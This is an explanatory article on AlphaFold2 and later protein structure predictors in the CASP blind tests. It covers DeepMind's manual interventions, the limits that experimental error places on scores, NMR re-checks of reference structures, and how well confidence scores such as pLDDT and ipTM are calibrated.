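AlphaFold2 entered CASP14 as a human group, so DeepMind had more time than the servers and could see their predictions. Copying those predictions can't explain AlphaFold2's lead, because the servers in CASP14 were only about as accurate as the best groups in CASP13. But the human category also allowed DeepMind's staff to intervene when the program performed poorly.

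The AlphaFold2 team intervened on a small number of targets. Each week, one researcher ran the program and checked every prediction for low pLDDT and other signs of trouble. When something looked wrong, the team looked for a quick fix for that target and tried to improve the program so that they would not have to intervene again. Jumper and colleagues describe three main cases.

T1024 is a transporter that can open towards the inside or the outside of a cell. AlphaFold2's first five predictions were almost identical, though the known structures of related proteins, which it used as templates, included both shapes. The team divided the templates into groups and cut the alignment from 5,702 sequences to 30 so that the network would pay more attention to the templates, and this produced the other shape. The team submitted two of the original predictions and three new ones, and the first of the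 new ones was closer to the experimental structure than any other submission in the round. The best full-length score rose from 60.8 to 79.3. However, the team's first choice was one of the original predictions, so the intervention helped only because CASP allowed five attempts.

Searching with the whole sequence gave better alignments for T1044, the RNA polymerase, but AlphaFold2 folded parts of the chain badly when it predicted the entire chain at once. The team used the improved alignments to predict several pieces separately, then gave the results to the network as artificial templates for the full chain. They later solved the problem without manual work by continuing to train the network on longer stretches of protein, 384 residues instead of 256.

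T1064 is a coronavirus protein for which the program found only 19 sequences. The team searched other databases and added five more. The team also built an experimental version of the network that could predict several different structures for the same protein, ran it repeatedly and chose the predictions with the highest pLDDT. It had first tested this approach to ranking on five other viral proteins and found that a higher pLDDT generally meant a more accurate structure. The team's top-ranked prediction scored almost 12 points above the average of its five submissions.

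In total, these interventions raised the average GDT_TS of AlphaFold2's first-ranked predictions by 1.14 points, to 88.0, so the program would have averaged about 86.9 without help. After the round, DeepMind reran all the targets with the automatic version it had by the end of CASP14. Compared with that version, the manual work added only 0.01 points. This second comparison is retrospective, and the team had improved the program in response to problems with these same targets. But the team had already used the improved version for some later targets during the round, before it could see their structures.

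Strictly speaking, CASP14 tested a team using a program that changed during the competition. The team's interventions were too small to explain AlphaFold2's lead, but the results could not show how well the program would work for other people.

### What happened after DeepMind released the program

DeepMind published AlphaFold2's method and code in July 2021, so researchers could run it on their own proteins without the company's help. David Baker's laboratory had meanwhile built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, using ideas from the few details DeepMind had revealed at the conference. The laboratory reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold2's, which suggests that DeepMind was not the only group that could achieve the result.

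Crystallographers have since repeated on a larger scale what the CASP14 laboratories did. Keegan, Simpkin and Rigden (2024), in *The success rate of processed predicted models in molecular replacement*, examined a large set of crystal structures whose phases researchers had originally determined by experiment. Using AlphaFold2 and other approaches, they could solve all but 3% by molecular replacement. The set contained only structures that someone had already solved, so the failure rate on new crystals may be higher. But *AlphaFold two years on* cites cases in which AlphaFold predictions worked after every model based on known structures had failed, as well as successes with a protein that had a new fold and one that researchers had designed from scratch.

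In *AlphaFold2 and CryoEM*, Hryc and Baker (2022) compared AlphaFold2's predictions with cryo-EM maps and found them reasonably accurate overall, but warned that some predictions not checked against data can be wrong. This agrees with CASP14, where about a third of the predictions scored below 90.

### What did "solved" mean?

Scientists argued more about how to describe AlphaFold2's scores than about the scores themselves. In *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), CASP announced that "an artificial intelligence (AI) solution to the challenge has been found". It added in a note at the end that the targets were single proteins or parts of them, not complexes. Moult told reporters that the problem was solved "in some sense", and in the overview of CASP14 he and his co-authors limited the claim to single proteins with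 a well-defined shape.

This leaves out much of what biologists want to know. Most proteins work together with other molecules, but AlphaFold2 predicted each chain on its own. It placed the residues around FoxB's haem groups correctly but could not add the haem, which the protein needs to work. Many proteins also change shape as they work, and some have no fixed shape. CASP14 had too few measurements of such behaviour to test predictions of it properly.

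Some critics thought even the narrower claim went too far, because AlphaFold2 uses related sequences and a real protein folds without them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues reply that on the hardest CASP14 targets, accuracy did not fall when fewer related sequences were available. In a much larger test, DeepMind found that accuracy did fall with fewer than about 30 related sequences, although some predictions based on a single sequence were still very good. The objection identifies a real weakness that affects a minority of proteins.

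Other critics said that AlphaFold2 does not explain how a protein folds. Bouatta and colleagues compare it to a powerful new experimental technique, which can reveal a protein's structure but not how the protein reached it. Lupas and colleagues consider the demand for understanding a matter of semantics, but they also describe AlphaFold2 as a first step, because a protein's sequence determines much more than one fixed shape. Whether AlphaFold2 solved the problem depends on how one defines the problem. CASP14 tested whether a program could predict structures, which a program can do without anyone understanding why it works.

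AlQuraishi defended the word "solved" on different grounds. Before CASP14, nobody knew whether existing ideas and data were enough for accurate prediction. He argued that once AlphaFold2 had shown they were, most of the remaining cases, including complexes, became engineering problems. Experts would know roughly what to do, even if the work took longer than everything before it. Later rounds are consistent with this view but do not prove it. Predictions of complexes improved greatly after 2020, but most groups in CASP16 still struggled to predict how antibodies bind to their targets.

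## What happens when predictions are as accurate as the experiments?

CASP scores a prediction by how far it is from an experimental reference structure, which also contains errors. These errors hardly mattered while most predictions were many ångströms off. Once AlphaFold2's predictions were typically within 1 or 2 Å of the reference, experimental error could account for much of the remaining difference. In the CASP14 overview, Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that it was usually safe in earlier rounds to attribute such differences to the computation, but that CASP14's results needed a more careful analysis.

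### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the highest agreement that a perfect prediction could be expected to reach, given the errors in the reference. If the errors in the prediction and the reference are independent of each other, their squares add:

(observed difference)² = (prediction error)² + (reference error)²

Suppose a reference structure has an error of 0.5 Å. Even a perfect prediction would differ from it by 0.5 Å. If a prediction differs from it by 0.7 Å, the prediction's own error is √(0.7² − 0.5²), or about 0.49 Å. The prediction is about as accurate as the experiment, but anyone who treated the reference as exact would overestimate the prediction's error as 0.7 Å.

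The formula treats the two errors alike, so the observed difference can't show which structure is more accurate. A prediction with an error of 0.2 Å differs by 0.54 Å from a reference with an error of 0.5 Å. The difference would be the same if the two errors were swapped.

When the observed difference is close to the reference error, a small mistake in estimating the reference error also has a large effect on the estimate of the prediction's error. If the observed difference is 0.52 Å and the reference error is 0.50 Å, the prediction's error is 0.14 Å. If the reference error is really 0.45 Å, the prediction's error is 0.26 Å, nearly twice as much. Few laboratories could estimate the accuracy of their structure to within 0.05 Å.

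Groups also become harder to rank. Two groups with true errors of 0.2 and 0.3 Å would differ from this reference by 0.54 and 0.58 Å, so the gap between them shrinks by more than half. If scores vary from target to target as much as before, detecting the difference takes about five times as many targets.

### Where the threshold of 90 comes from

CASP's organisers based their threshold for experimental accuracy, a GDT_TS of about 90, on trends in prediction scores rather than on measured errors. For each round, they plotted the best score on every target against the target's difficulty and drew a trend line. In earlier rounds the lines fell steeply as difficulty increased, but at the easy end they met the axis at about 90. The organisers took this as roughly the best agreement to expect, and counted higher scores as competitive with experiment.

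This is a reasonable working rule, but the lines for earlier CASPs may also have levelled off because predictors were copying templates that differed slightly from the targets. The CASP14 line starts at about 95, so the ceiling for easy targets must be above 90.

Random errors in the positions of atoms are unlikely to produce a ceiling as low as 90. If they followed a normal distribution and had a typical size of 0.5 Å, a perfect prediction would still score above 99. They would have to be about 1 Å to bring the score down to 90. Larger shifts in a few places could do it more easily. Suppose a fifth of a protein's residues are in loops that neighbouring molecules in the crystal have pushed 3 Å out of their natural positions. A perfect prediction of the natural shape would then score

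(80 + 80 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 90.

Daniel Rigden, who assessed a CASP14 category for improving existing models, found evidence that contacts between molecules in a crystal can shift parts of a protein. On seven targets, the best models differed from the experimental structure only in small regions, which no refinement method could bring into line with it. Of the 105 residues in these regions, 64 were near a contact between molecules in the crystal. Predictors had not been told how the molecules packed. Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude that the models are probably closer than the crystal structures to the protein's shape in a living cell. The evidence would be stronger with a baseline, because surface loops are both more likely to touch a neighbouring molecule and harder to predict.

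Agreement also fell with the quality of the experimental data. It was highest for higher-resolution X-ray structures, lower for low-resolution ones and lowest for cryo-EM structures. But easier targets also tended to have better data. About 90% of the easiest targets had higher-resolution X-ray data, while most targets without templates had low-resolution X-ray, cryo-EM or NMR data. Kryshtafovych and colleagues therefore could not determine conclusively whether poorer data or harder targets explained the lower agreement.

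### Checking both structures against the raw data

The most direct way to settle a disagreement is to check which structure better explains the original measurements. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) did this for the round's three NMR targets.

Their main data came from a type of NMR spectrum called NOESY, in which a peak appears when two hydrogen atoms are less than about 5 Å apart. Spectroscopists have to work out which pair of atoms caused each peak, and many peaks fit several pairs. Huang and colleagues used the peaks before anyone had assigned them to particular pairs, so their test did not depend on the laboratory's interpretation. For each structure, they calculated the recall R, the share of peaks that the structure can explain, and the precision P, the share of its short distances that appear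 as peaks. They combined the two into

F = 2RP / (R + P)

and rescaled F to give a DP score, which is 0 for a freely rotating chain and 1 for the best fit that the data allow. Accurate structures generally score above 0.6.

The first target, T1055, is part of a protein from the vaccinia virus. AlphaFold2's prediction had a GDT_TS of about 90, and its best DP score was 0.63, against 0.58 for the best of the 20 structures that made up the reference. In the spectrum, 54 peaks fitted only the reference and 7 fitted only the prediction. But the DP score also depends on how many short distances a structure implies that are absent from the spectrum. The prediction had fewer of these, probably because its side chains were packed more realistically.

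T1027 is a light-producing enzyme from a marine animal, and AlphaFold2's best GDT_TS for it was only 67. In the reference, a helix from the start of the chain sits in the core of the protein. AlphaFold2 put a helix from the end of the chain there, and the two can't occupy the space at the same time. The reference structures fit the raw data better, with DP scores of 0.64 to 0.68, while AlphaFold2's best was 0.58.

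But the protein is very mobile, and a few peaks near the end of the chain fitted only AlphaFold2's arrangement. Huang and colleagues think a small share of the molecules may adopt it. Other NMR measurements showed no sign of the extra helix, so the share can't be large. AlphaFold2 missed the main shape, though it may have found a real but rare one.

AlphaFold2 did worst on T1029, a protein that a cyanobacterium needs to control biofilm growth, with a GDT_TS of 47. The reference structure had passed the usual quality checks, and the PDB's validation report flagged no serious problems. Yet the best predictions fitted the NOESY data better than the reference did. Huang and colleagues then used an AlphaFold2 model to reinterpret the peaks. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* (Tejero, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the revised structure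 also agreed better than the original with measurements of bond directions and the chain's rigidity. Ning Zhang and Andy LiWang, who had helped make the original samples, co-authored the reanalysis.

The usual checks can miss such a mistake because they mostly test whether a structure is physically plausible and fits the distances the laboratory derived from the peaks. If the laboratory assigned peaks to the wrong pairs of atoms, a wrong structure can pass both tests.

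T1027 and T1029 both had low scores, but the raw data favoured the reference for T1027 and the prediction for T1029. Assessors therefore can't excuse a low score just because the reference might be wrong. AlphaFold2's estimates of its own errors don't resolve the question either. They were less accurate for the doubtful NMR targets, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that such a mismatch might indicate an unreliable reference. For T1027, that inference would have wrongly cast doubt on the reference, which supports Hryc and Baker's warning about unchecked predictions.

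Tejero and colleagues tested AlphaFold on a wider sample of six small, fairly rigid proteins whose structures laboratories had determined by both NMR and crystallography. Its models generally fitted the NMR data at least as well as the experimental structures did. AlphaFold had not trained on NMR structures, so it could not have copied those. But the test was retrospective, and the training data, which ran to April 2018, may have included the crystal structures of the same proteins.

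Weak data can make a prediction worse. In CASP13, the organisers gave some groups sparse NMR data, most of it simulated, for 13 test cases. For seven of them, the best prediction made without the data was more accurate than the best made with it.

### Flat scores in CASP16

If most predictions have reached the noise ceiling, better methods will no longer raise the scores much. The results for single proteins in recent rounds fit this pattern. The median of the best scores has been above 90 since 2020. It rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, even though AlphaFold 3 had become available. The share of predictions within 1 Å of the reference did not rise, but the number of poor predictions fell. The CASP16 overview by Kryshtafovych and colleagues concludes that, for most proteins, predictions probably agree with experiments as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. *Practical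 outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) likewise sees "barely any space for further improvements at the backbone level", but reports that local details and the effects of mutations are still difficult to model.

Scores on some targets could also plausibly have levelled off because most groups relied on AlphaFold and shared its weaknesses. The best prediction scored below 90 on 21 of the 54 evaluation units, and 18 of these came from proteins at least 500 residues long. GDT_TS penalizes large proteins because small errors in angle add up to large displacements across the structure. The case for a noise ceiling is much stronger for the other 33 units.

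Yuan and colleagues found that predictions agreed better with well-resolved references than with poorly resolved ones, and worse with references whose geometry was physically implausible. Errors in the references would produce this pattern, but poorly resolved proteins also tend to be harder to predict. The single NMR target, T1226, shows why reference error needs to be tested as an explanation in each case. Many groups predicted a helix where the reference has a flexible loop. Yuan and colleagues think the helix may be a real alternative shape, but nobody has yet done the experiment that would show this.

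Other disagreements were clearly errors in the predictions. One target was a fragment of a viral protein that the laboratory had cut in the middle of a domain. In the experiment, the remaining part of that domain folded back against the rest of the protein, but most groups predicted that it would stick out as a long helix. Four of the five models from Björn Wallner's group resembled the experimental structure, as did a few from other groups. These models are unlikely to have all matched a wrong structure by chance, so their agreement with the experiment is good evidence that the experimental structure was right.

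Rank means little near the top of the table. CASP's *groups analysis* lists average GDT_TS scores of 87.61, 87.56, 87.11 and 87.13 for the first four entries. These differ by at most half a point, which a biologist would be unlikely to notice. The third entry has a lower average than the fourth because CASP ranked them by z-score.

Predictions have become good enough to help correct experimental structures. CASP16's cryo-EM assessor compared experimental and predicted structures with the maps and suggested possible improvements to the experimental structures of three targets. In CASP14, correcting the structure of Herzberg's virus protein depended on identifying which of two prolines (a kind of amino acid) had the "cis" shape, which only about one proline in 15 adopts. AlphaFold2's model had the correct proline in that shape.

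### Repeated experiments and practical tests

Laboratories can estimate the noise ceiling by measuring the same thing twice. If two independent experiments each have an error of 0.5 Å, their structures will differ by √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71 Å. A prediction that differs from either experiment by less than 0.71 Å is more accurate than a single experiment.

CASP16 used this approach for the water and ions around a ribozyme, an RNA molecule that acts as an enzyme. These particles move constantly, so there is no single correct arrangement. Twelve groups made 18 submissions, each typically containing more than 100 possible arrangements. The assessors averaged each submission into a map of where the water and ions were likely to be, then used four measures to compare it with maps from two independent cryo-EM studies. They used the agreement between the two experimental maps to estimate the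 best agreement a prediction could be expected to reach.

This estimate is, if anything, too low, because a perfect prediction has no noise of its own. If two equally noisy maps have a correlation of 0.64 and their errors are independent, a perfect prediction would have a correlation of √0.64 = 0.8 with either of them. The predictions were well below even 0.64, so there was room for improvement. Some of the gap could have come from radiation damage, movement of the RNA or uncertainty about the exact composition of the solvent, rather than from the simulations.

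Repeating an experiment does not reveal errors that both runs share. Two crystals in which the molecules pack in the same way will distort the same loops, so the two structures may agree closely with each other but differ from the protein's natural shape. A second method, such as NMR, is a better check for such errors.

Practical tests, such as molecular replacement with AlphaFold2's models in CASP14, don't compare predictions with reference coordinates. Such a test shows that a prediction is good enough for one purpose, but it usually can't show which of two very good predictions is better.

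The accuracy needed also depends on the purpose. Specialists usually count a predicted ligand position as a success if its RMSD is below 2.5 Å. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that this is accurate enough for chemists deciding which compound to make next, and consider 1 Å more realistic. AlphaFold 3's median RMSD on the CASP16 ligands was just over 1 Å, so only about half of its predictions would meet that standard.

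### References built from predictions

Subtracting the reference error works only if the errors in the prediction and the reference are independent. Their independence becomes doubtful once laboratories use predictions to determine structures. In 2021 Kryshtafovych and colleagues expected crystallographers to do so "very frequently".

A prediction can bias the maps in molecular replacement, and it can also influence results in cryo-EM and NMR. In cryo-EM, a researcher who starts from a prediction may have no reason to move its atoms where the map is blurred. In NMR, a prediction can help decide which pair of atoms caused an ambiguous peak, as in the reanalysis of T1029. The original structure of T1029 also relied on a computed model to interpret the peaks, from a program called CS-Rosetta, so the problem is older than AlphaFold.

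If the errors in the prediction and the reference have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

d² = m² + e² − 2ρme

where d is the observed difference, m the prediction's error and e the reference's. Suppose m and e are both 0.5 Å. With independent errors, d is 0.71 Å. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 0.32 Å, although neither structure has become more accurate. A rival program with the same error of 0.5 Å but different mistakes would still be 0.71 Å from the reference, so it would appear to be less than half as accurate.

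Repeating the experiment doesn't solve this problem if both laboratories start from the same prediction, because both structures may contain its mistakes. Later programs may also repeat AlphaFold's errors, because they will train on any structures built from its models that enter the PDB.

In CASP14, laboratories solved four structures with AlphaFold2's help, and those structures could then serve as references for its models. This can bias a reference toward the model being judged. Good data limit the bias because researchers must change whatever doesn't fit them. AlphaFold2's model of Af1503 scored only about 80 against the structure it had helped to solve, so the reference was far from a copy. The risk is greatest where the data are weak, which is also where an independent reference would be most useful.

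Assessors can reduce the problem by scoring predictions against measurements that have not been interpreted using a model, such as unassigned NOESY peaks. If laboratories also recorded whether they had started from a prediction and which parts of it they had changed, assessors could report the results for independently built references separately.

### Harder targets in 2026

CASP has responded to the plateau mainly by testing harder problems. Its 2026 round has a separate category for complexes of antibodies and other immune molecules. In CASP16, more than 30% of the protein complexes were highly challenging, particularly those with antibodies, and Zhang and colleagues report that each group predicted only about a quarter of these correctly.

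The other structure categories covered ligands, RNA and DNA, molecules with several shapes, and difficult proteins. CASP defined the last group as membrane proteins, proteins with little evolutionary information, and proteins or complexes of more than 1,000 residues. Including membrane proteins is a little surprising, because recent rounds had shown no difference in accuracy between them and other proteins. But that comparison used only 15 evaluation units, so it could have missed a modest difference.

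For some of the molecules with several shapes, CASP planned to compare predictions directly with low-resolution measurements instead of a finished structure. Gaetano Montelione, who co-authored both NMR studies, led the assessment. The rankings can depend on the type of measurement. When CASP16 tried this with a flexible link between two protein domains, the predictions that best matched X-ray scattering data did not rank highly on NMR data, and none of the 35 came close to matching both.

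CASP considers a target probably unsuitable if AlphaFold 3 can model it well. This rule keeps scores away from the noise ceiling, but it may also raise the share of faulty references, because AlphaFold 3 will appear to fail whenever the laboratory's structure is wrong. Suppose 5 out of 100 structures contain serious errors, and AlphaFold 3 fails on 20 of the 95 sound ones. If CASP kept only the 25 apparent failures, 20% of its targets would have faulty references, up from 5%. Checking the disputed regions against the raw data is therefore more important in a round of hard targets than in an ordinary one.

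Mao and Yang reported that the team from Nankai University and Tianjin ranked first in categories including immune complexes and protein complexes overall. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs on expanded evolutionary data and then selects among the structures they predict. The report, based on information from the team's own supercomputer centre, gives rankings but no accuracy scores. First place for immune complexes could therefore mean a breakthrough or only a small lead in a category where most predictions still fail.

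## Can a blind test check how well a predictor knows its own errors?

In CASP16 each group got only about a quarter of the hardest protein complexes right, so a biologist who predicts the structure of a new complex needs a way to tell whether the prediction is right. Even a program that usually fails would be useful if it came with a reliable estimate of its error. CASP considers a predicted structure without such an estimate to be "of very limited value".

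CASP also tests accuracy estimates blind, by comparing them with the accuracy that assessors later measure. Predictors submit self-estimates with their own models (predicted structures), and groups submit third-party estimates for models that others made.

### What makes an estimate good?

Suppose three methods estimate the lDDT, the score for local distances, of the same four models:

| Model | True lDDT | Method A | Method B | Method C |
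|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Method A ranks the models correctly but is badly calibrated, because every estimate is 0.10 too high. Method B's estimates are right on average but don't distinguish good models from bad ones. Method C ranks the best model first but puts the other three in reverse order.

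Which of these faults matters depends on the user. A chemist who has one model and wants to know whether it is good enough to design a drug with needs good calibration. A laboratory that can afford to test 20 of 200 candidates needs the right order. Someone who has generated thousands of models of one protein and will keep only one needs the right pick. Assessors measure the quality of the pick by the selection loss:

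loss = best available score − score of the model picked

Methods A and C both pick model 1, so their loss is 0. A method that picked model 3 would have a loss of 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25. A method can have a loss of 0 and still pick a bad model if all the models in the set are bad.

In practice, too, a program can order models poorly and still pick the best one. *Highlights of Model Quality Assessment in CASP16* (Fadini, Adiyaman and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called EnQA that judged models of haemoglobin bound to a nanobody, a small relative of an antibody. Its estimates had a correlation of −0.01 with the true scores, but it picked the best model.

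### How AlphaFold estimates its own accuracy

AlphaFold2's pLDDT comes from a small network attached to the end of the main one. The main network represents each residue by 384 numbers, from which the small network estimates that residue's lDDT. According to *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, DeepMind calculated the lDDT that predictions had achieved against crystal structures and trained the small network to reproduce those values. For a new protein, the small network has no measured structure to compare against, so it relies on whatever patterns distinguished good predictions from bad ones during training.

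In CASP, groups write their confidence estimates into the coordinate file, in a column that crystallographers use for the uncertainty of each atom's position. CASP used to ask for the expected error of each atom in ångströms, but that error depends on how the assessors superpose the structures and where they divide the protein. Since 2022, CASP has used pLDDT as the standard.

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, checked pLDDT on 10,795 protein chains whose structures were newer than the training data. The best-fitting line was

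lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

on a scale from 0 to 100. A chain with a pLDDT of 90 could thus be expected to score 88.6. The calibration was very good on average, but the correlation was 0.76, so pLDDT accounted for only about 58% of the variation between chains. This was DeepMind's own retrospective test. The blind results from CASP15 support it: *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* ranks AlphaFold2's self-estimates among the most accurate available, with those of a rival program, ESMFold, a little behind.

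Confidence estimates make a large set of predictions much easier to use. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports predicted structures for 98.5% of human proteins. But only 58% of the residues in human proteins had a confidence score (pLDDT) above 70, which usually means that the backbone is right, and 36% had one above 90, where most side chains also point the right way. Long stretches below 50 often have no fixed shape, at least until the protein binds a partner. A low score may therefore mean that there is no single structure to predict, not just that the prediction is likely to be wrong.

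pLDDT doesn't show whether two well-predicted parts of a protein are at the right angle to each other. For this AlphaFold2 provides a second estimate, the predicted aligned error, which covers pairs of residues. Google DeepMind (2021) illustrated the difference with two human proteins. Both had confidently predicted parts, but only one had a confident arrangement of those parts.

CASP16's assessors compared the self-estimates of 54 groups on 93 evaluation units by the typical difference between the predicted score (pLDDT) and the model's actual lDDT. *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16* reports that the best results all came from groups that mostly gave a separate value for each atom, and that the top groups had all used AlphaFold 3. One group, PLMfold, seemed to have improved on AlphaFold 3's estimates, but its lead over the AlphaFold 3 server disappeared when the assessors removed three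 units. The assessors found little evidence that other groups had altered AlphaFold's values. The ranking therefore mainly compared AlphaFold 3 with AlphaFold2, and AlphaFold 3's estimates were more accurate.

The assessors counted all five models for each target, accurate or not, so a group could do well with a poor structure if it correctly marked the structure as poor. This is the right way to test self-knowledge, but a high rank for self-estimates is therefore no evidence that a group's structures are good.

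The assessors also tested whether the estimates were useful in practice. Crystallographers and cryo-EM groups can give less weight to the doubtful parts of a model when they fit it to their data. For models from the AlphaFold 3 server, weighting by pLDDT raised the expected quality of the fit by about a third.

### Picking one model out of 8,040

CASP16 also tested self-estimates and third-party estimates on the same models, which came from MassiveFold. The project ran AlphaFold2 with many different settings, usually producing about 8,040 models per target, and other groups had to pick the five best. For many single proteins, the models were nearly identical and the choice hardly mattered, so Kryshtafovych and colleagues counted only the 24 targets on which the models' lDDT varied by at least 0.2.

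On these targets, picking the model with the best AlphaFold2 self-estimate gave a median loss of about 0.02, compared with about 0.05 for the best independent methods. If the best available model had an lDDT of 0.85, these losses would mean picking a model at 0.83 or 0.80. Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude, as in earlier rounds, that outsiders have difficulty beating estimates built into the prediction program. The program's developers can use information from inside the network, while outsiders usually have only the finished coordinates.

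AlphaFold2 did less well in the assessors' own ranking, which compared each group's five choices with the five best models and combined lDDT with several measures of overall shape. By this standard, most groups beat AlphaFold2's confidence scores on single proteins. DeepMind trained pLDDT to predict lDDT, so a test based on lDDT alone particularly favours it. The self-estimates were better at finding the model with the most accurate local detail, but not necessarily the best model in every respect.

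The assessors found that most groups beat AlphaFold2's confidence scores on complexes whose chains were all identical, but not on those whose chains differed. SHORTLE, the most consistent group across all three types of target, compared statistical properties of each model with those of 6,000 high-quality experimental structures, without using deep learning.

In *PSBench*, Neupane, Liu and Cheng (2025) report a blind test on 32 complexes from the same round. AlphaFold-Multimer's confidence score ranked the models poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.14, while their own method, GATE, reached 0.28. But the average losses were almost the same, at 0.106 and 0.102 on the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the overall shapes match. The models were already the top choices of dozens of prediction pipelines, which probably made them harder to rank.

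### When most models share the same mistake

Consensus scoring, the simplest third-party method, requires no knowledge of proteins. It scores each model by its average similarity to all the others. This often works because good models look alike, while bad models tend to be wrong in different ways.

Suppose three of ten models are right and have a similarity of 0.95 to one another. The other seven are wrong in different ways and have a similarity of 0.40 to every other model. Each correct model scores

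(2 × 0.95 + 7 × 0.40) / 9 = 0.52

and each wrong one scores 0.40, so consensus picks a correct model even though most of the models are wrong. Now suppose that the seven wrong models share the same mistake and have a similarity of 0.90 to one another. Each of them scores

(6 × 0.90 + 3 × 0.40) / 9 = 0.73

and consensus picks a wrong model.

Consensus selection worked on some CASP16 targets and failed on others. For one complex, T1269v1o, 58% of the models had a TM-score above 0.7, and a consensus method picked the best model, which scored 0.978. For another, T1218o, the largest cluster consisted of similar bad models, and the same method had a loss of 0.635. Fadini and colleagues report that GATE reduces this problem by sampling evenly from the clusters. On a nanobody complex, GATE had a loss of 0.003, compared with 0.377 for consensus. But the two methods had nearly the same average loss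 over all targets, because GATE did worse on others.

Consensus was still hard to beat at judging interfaces, where the chains of a complex meet. Kryshtafovych and colleagues measured loss on the QS-score, which reflects the share of interface contacts shared by a model and the reference. Simple consensus had a median loss of about 0.1, and the best participating method, ModFOLDdock2, did slightly worse. For most targets, at least one group picked a model close to the best, but no single group did so consistently. ModFOLDdock2 did better than consensus in the assessors' ranking of interface estimates, which also depends on correct ordering.

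A biologist can rarely use consensus in this form because it needs hundreds of models, preferably from different programs. Some groups therefore generate a few reference models and compare each candidate with them. This works only if the reference models are good. MIEnsembles-Server used the method on T1249v1, a protein with two alternative shapes. Its modelling program had produced both shapes, but AlphaFold2's confidence score was lower for the correct one for this target. All five reference models were therefore wrong, and the group picked a model with a TM-score of 0.377 when one with 0.979 was available.

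Agreement between groups is weaker evidence than it used to be, because most groups now build on AlphaFold. Ten models from programs that share a weakness may provide little more evidence than one model. The same is true of agreement among AI systems trained on the same structures.

### Confident errors

A confidence score is most dangerous when it is high for a wrong structure. *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* tested several programs on complexes of proteins with aptamers, short pieces of DNA or RNA that bind to a particular molecule. It used ipTM, a confidence score from 0 to 1 for how the chains of a complex fit together. Boltz-2 gave nearly every complex an ipTM above 0.8, including several whose interfaces it had predicted much less accurately. AlphaFold 3's scores followed the true accuracy more closely.

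ipTM summarises the predicted aligned errors between residues in different chains. It is more informative than a score for the whole complex, which can be high because each chain is right by itself. Genz (2025), in *Assessing scoring metrics for AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 protein complex predictions*, confirmed on 223 pairs of proteins that interface scores are the more reliable guide. But an ipTM of 0.8 does not mean that the model has an 80% chance of being right, although people often read it that way.

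Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (October 2026) measured how misleading it is to read ipTM as a probability in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*. They used DockQ, an interface score on which 0.23 counts as acceptable, 0.49 as medium and 0.80 as high quality. A single ipTM value can't be the probability of passing each of these thresholds, since fewer models pass the stricter ones.

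To measure calibration, they sorted the predictions into ten bins by ipTM and compared the average ipTM in each bin with the share of models that passed. If a bin held 100 models with an average ipTM of 0.85 and 60 of them passed, the gap would be 25 percentage points. The calibration error is the average gap over all bins, weighted by the number of models in each. They then fitted a separate correction for each threshold, using a rising step function that converts ipTM into the observed success rate. This correction can create ties but never reverses the order of two models.

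They fitted the correction on 1,922 varied complexes, always testing it on complexes they had left out of the fit. They also applied it unchanged to 304 complexes from the AlphaFold Database, a public collection of predictions. The calibration errors, in percentage points, were:

| DockQ threshold | Varied complexes, raw ipTM | Varied complexes, corrected | AlphaFold Database, raw ipTM | AlphaFold Database, same correction |
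|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 11.6 |
| 0.49 | 19.6 | 0.9 | 9.2 | 16.3 |
| 0.80 | 44.3 | 1.2 | 30.9 | 8.1 |

The correction worked very well on complexes like those it was fitted to, but it worsened calibration at two of the three thresholds on the other collection.

### Can an estimate be trusted on a new kind of target?

ipTM's ability to order models carried over much better than its calibration. If one picks a successful and an unsuccessful model at random, the successful one had the higher ipTM about 88 to 91% of the time among the varied complexes, and 87 to 89% of the time in the AlphaFold Database set.

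Calibration is more fragile because it also depends on how common success is. Suppose a program gives a high score to 80% of its correct models and 20% of its wrong ones. If half of all its models are correct, the share of high-scoring models that are correct is

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 80%.

On harder targets, where only a quarter of its models are correct, the share falls to

(0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 57%.

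The score separates right predictions from wrong ones equally well in both cases, but a user who learned to trust it on the easier targets would be wrong far more often than expected on the harder ones. On very unfamiliar targets, the score may also separate right from wrong predictions less well.

The remedy is to measure some answers of the new kind. In the AlphaFold Database set, Sagadinov and colleagues needed about 30 complexes with known structures to improve on raw ipTM's calibration at the two lower thresholds, and as few as five at the highest. But they tested only pairs of proteins known to bind each other, because DockQ requires a measured complex. Their results therefore can't show how often ipTM is high for proteins that don't bind, and such false positives are a serious risk for anyone searching for new interactions.

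CASP17 extended the blind test of self-estimates to RNA and DNA structures and to proteins with ligands, two areas where predictions often fail. It also dropped single proteins from the third-party test and kept the interfaces of protein complexes. Good self-estimates could be especially valuable for ligands. In CASP16, at least one group placed the ligand accurately for almost every target, but individual programs often failed. A chemist could run several programs and keep the best answer if the self-estimates showed which one it was.

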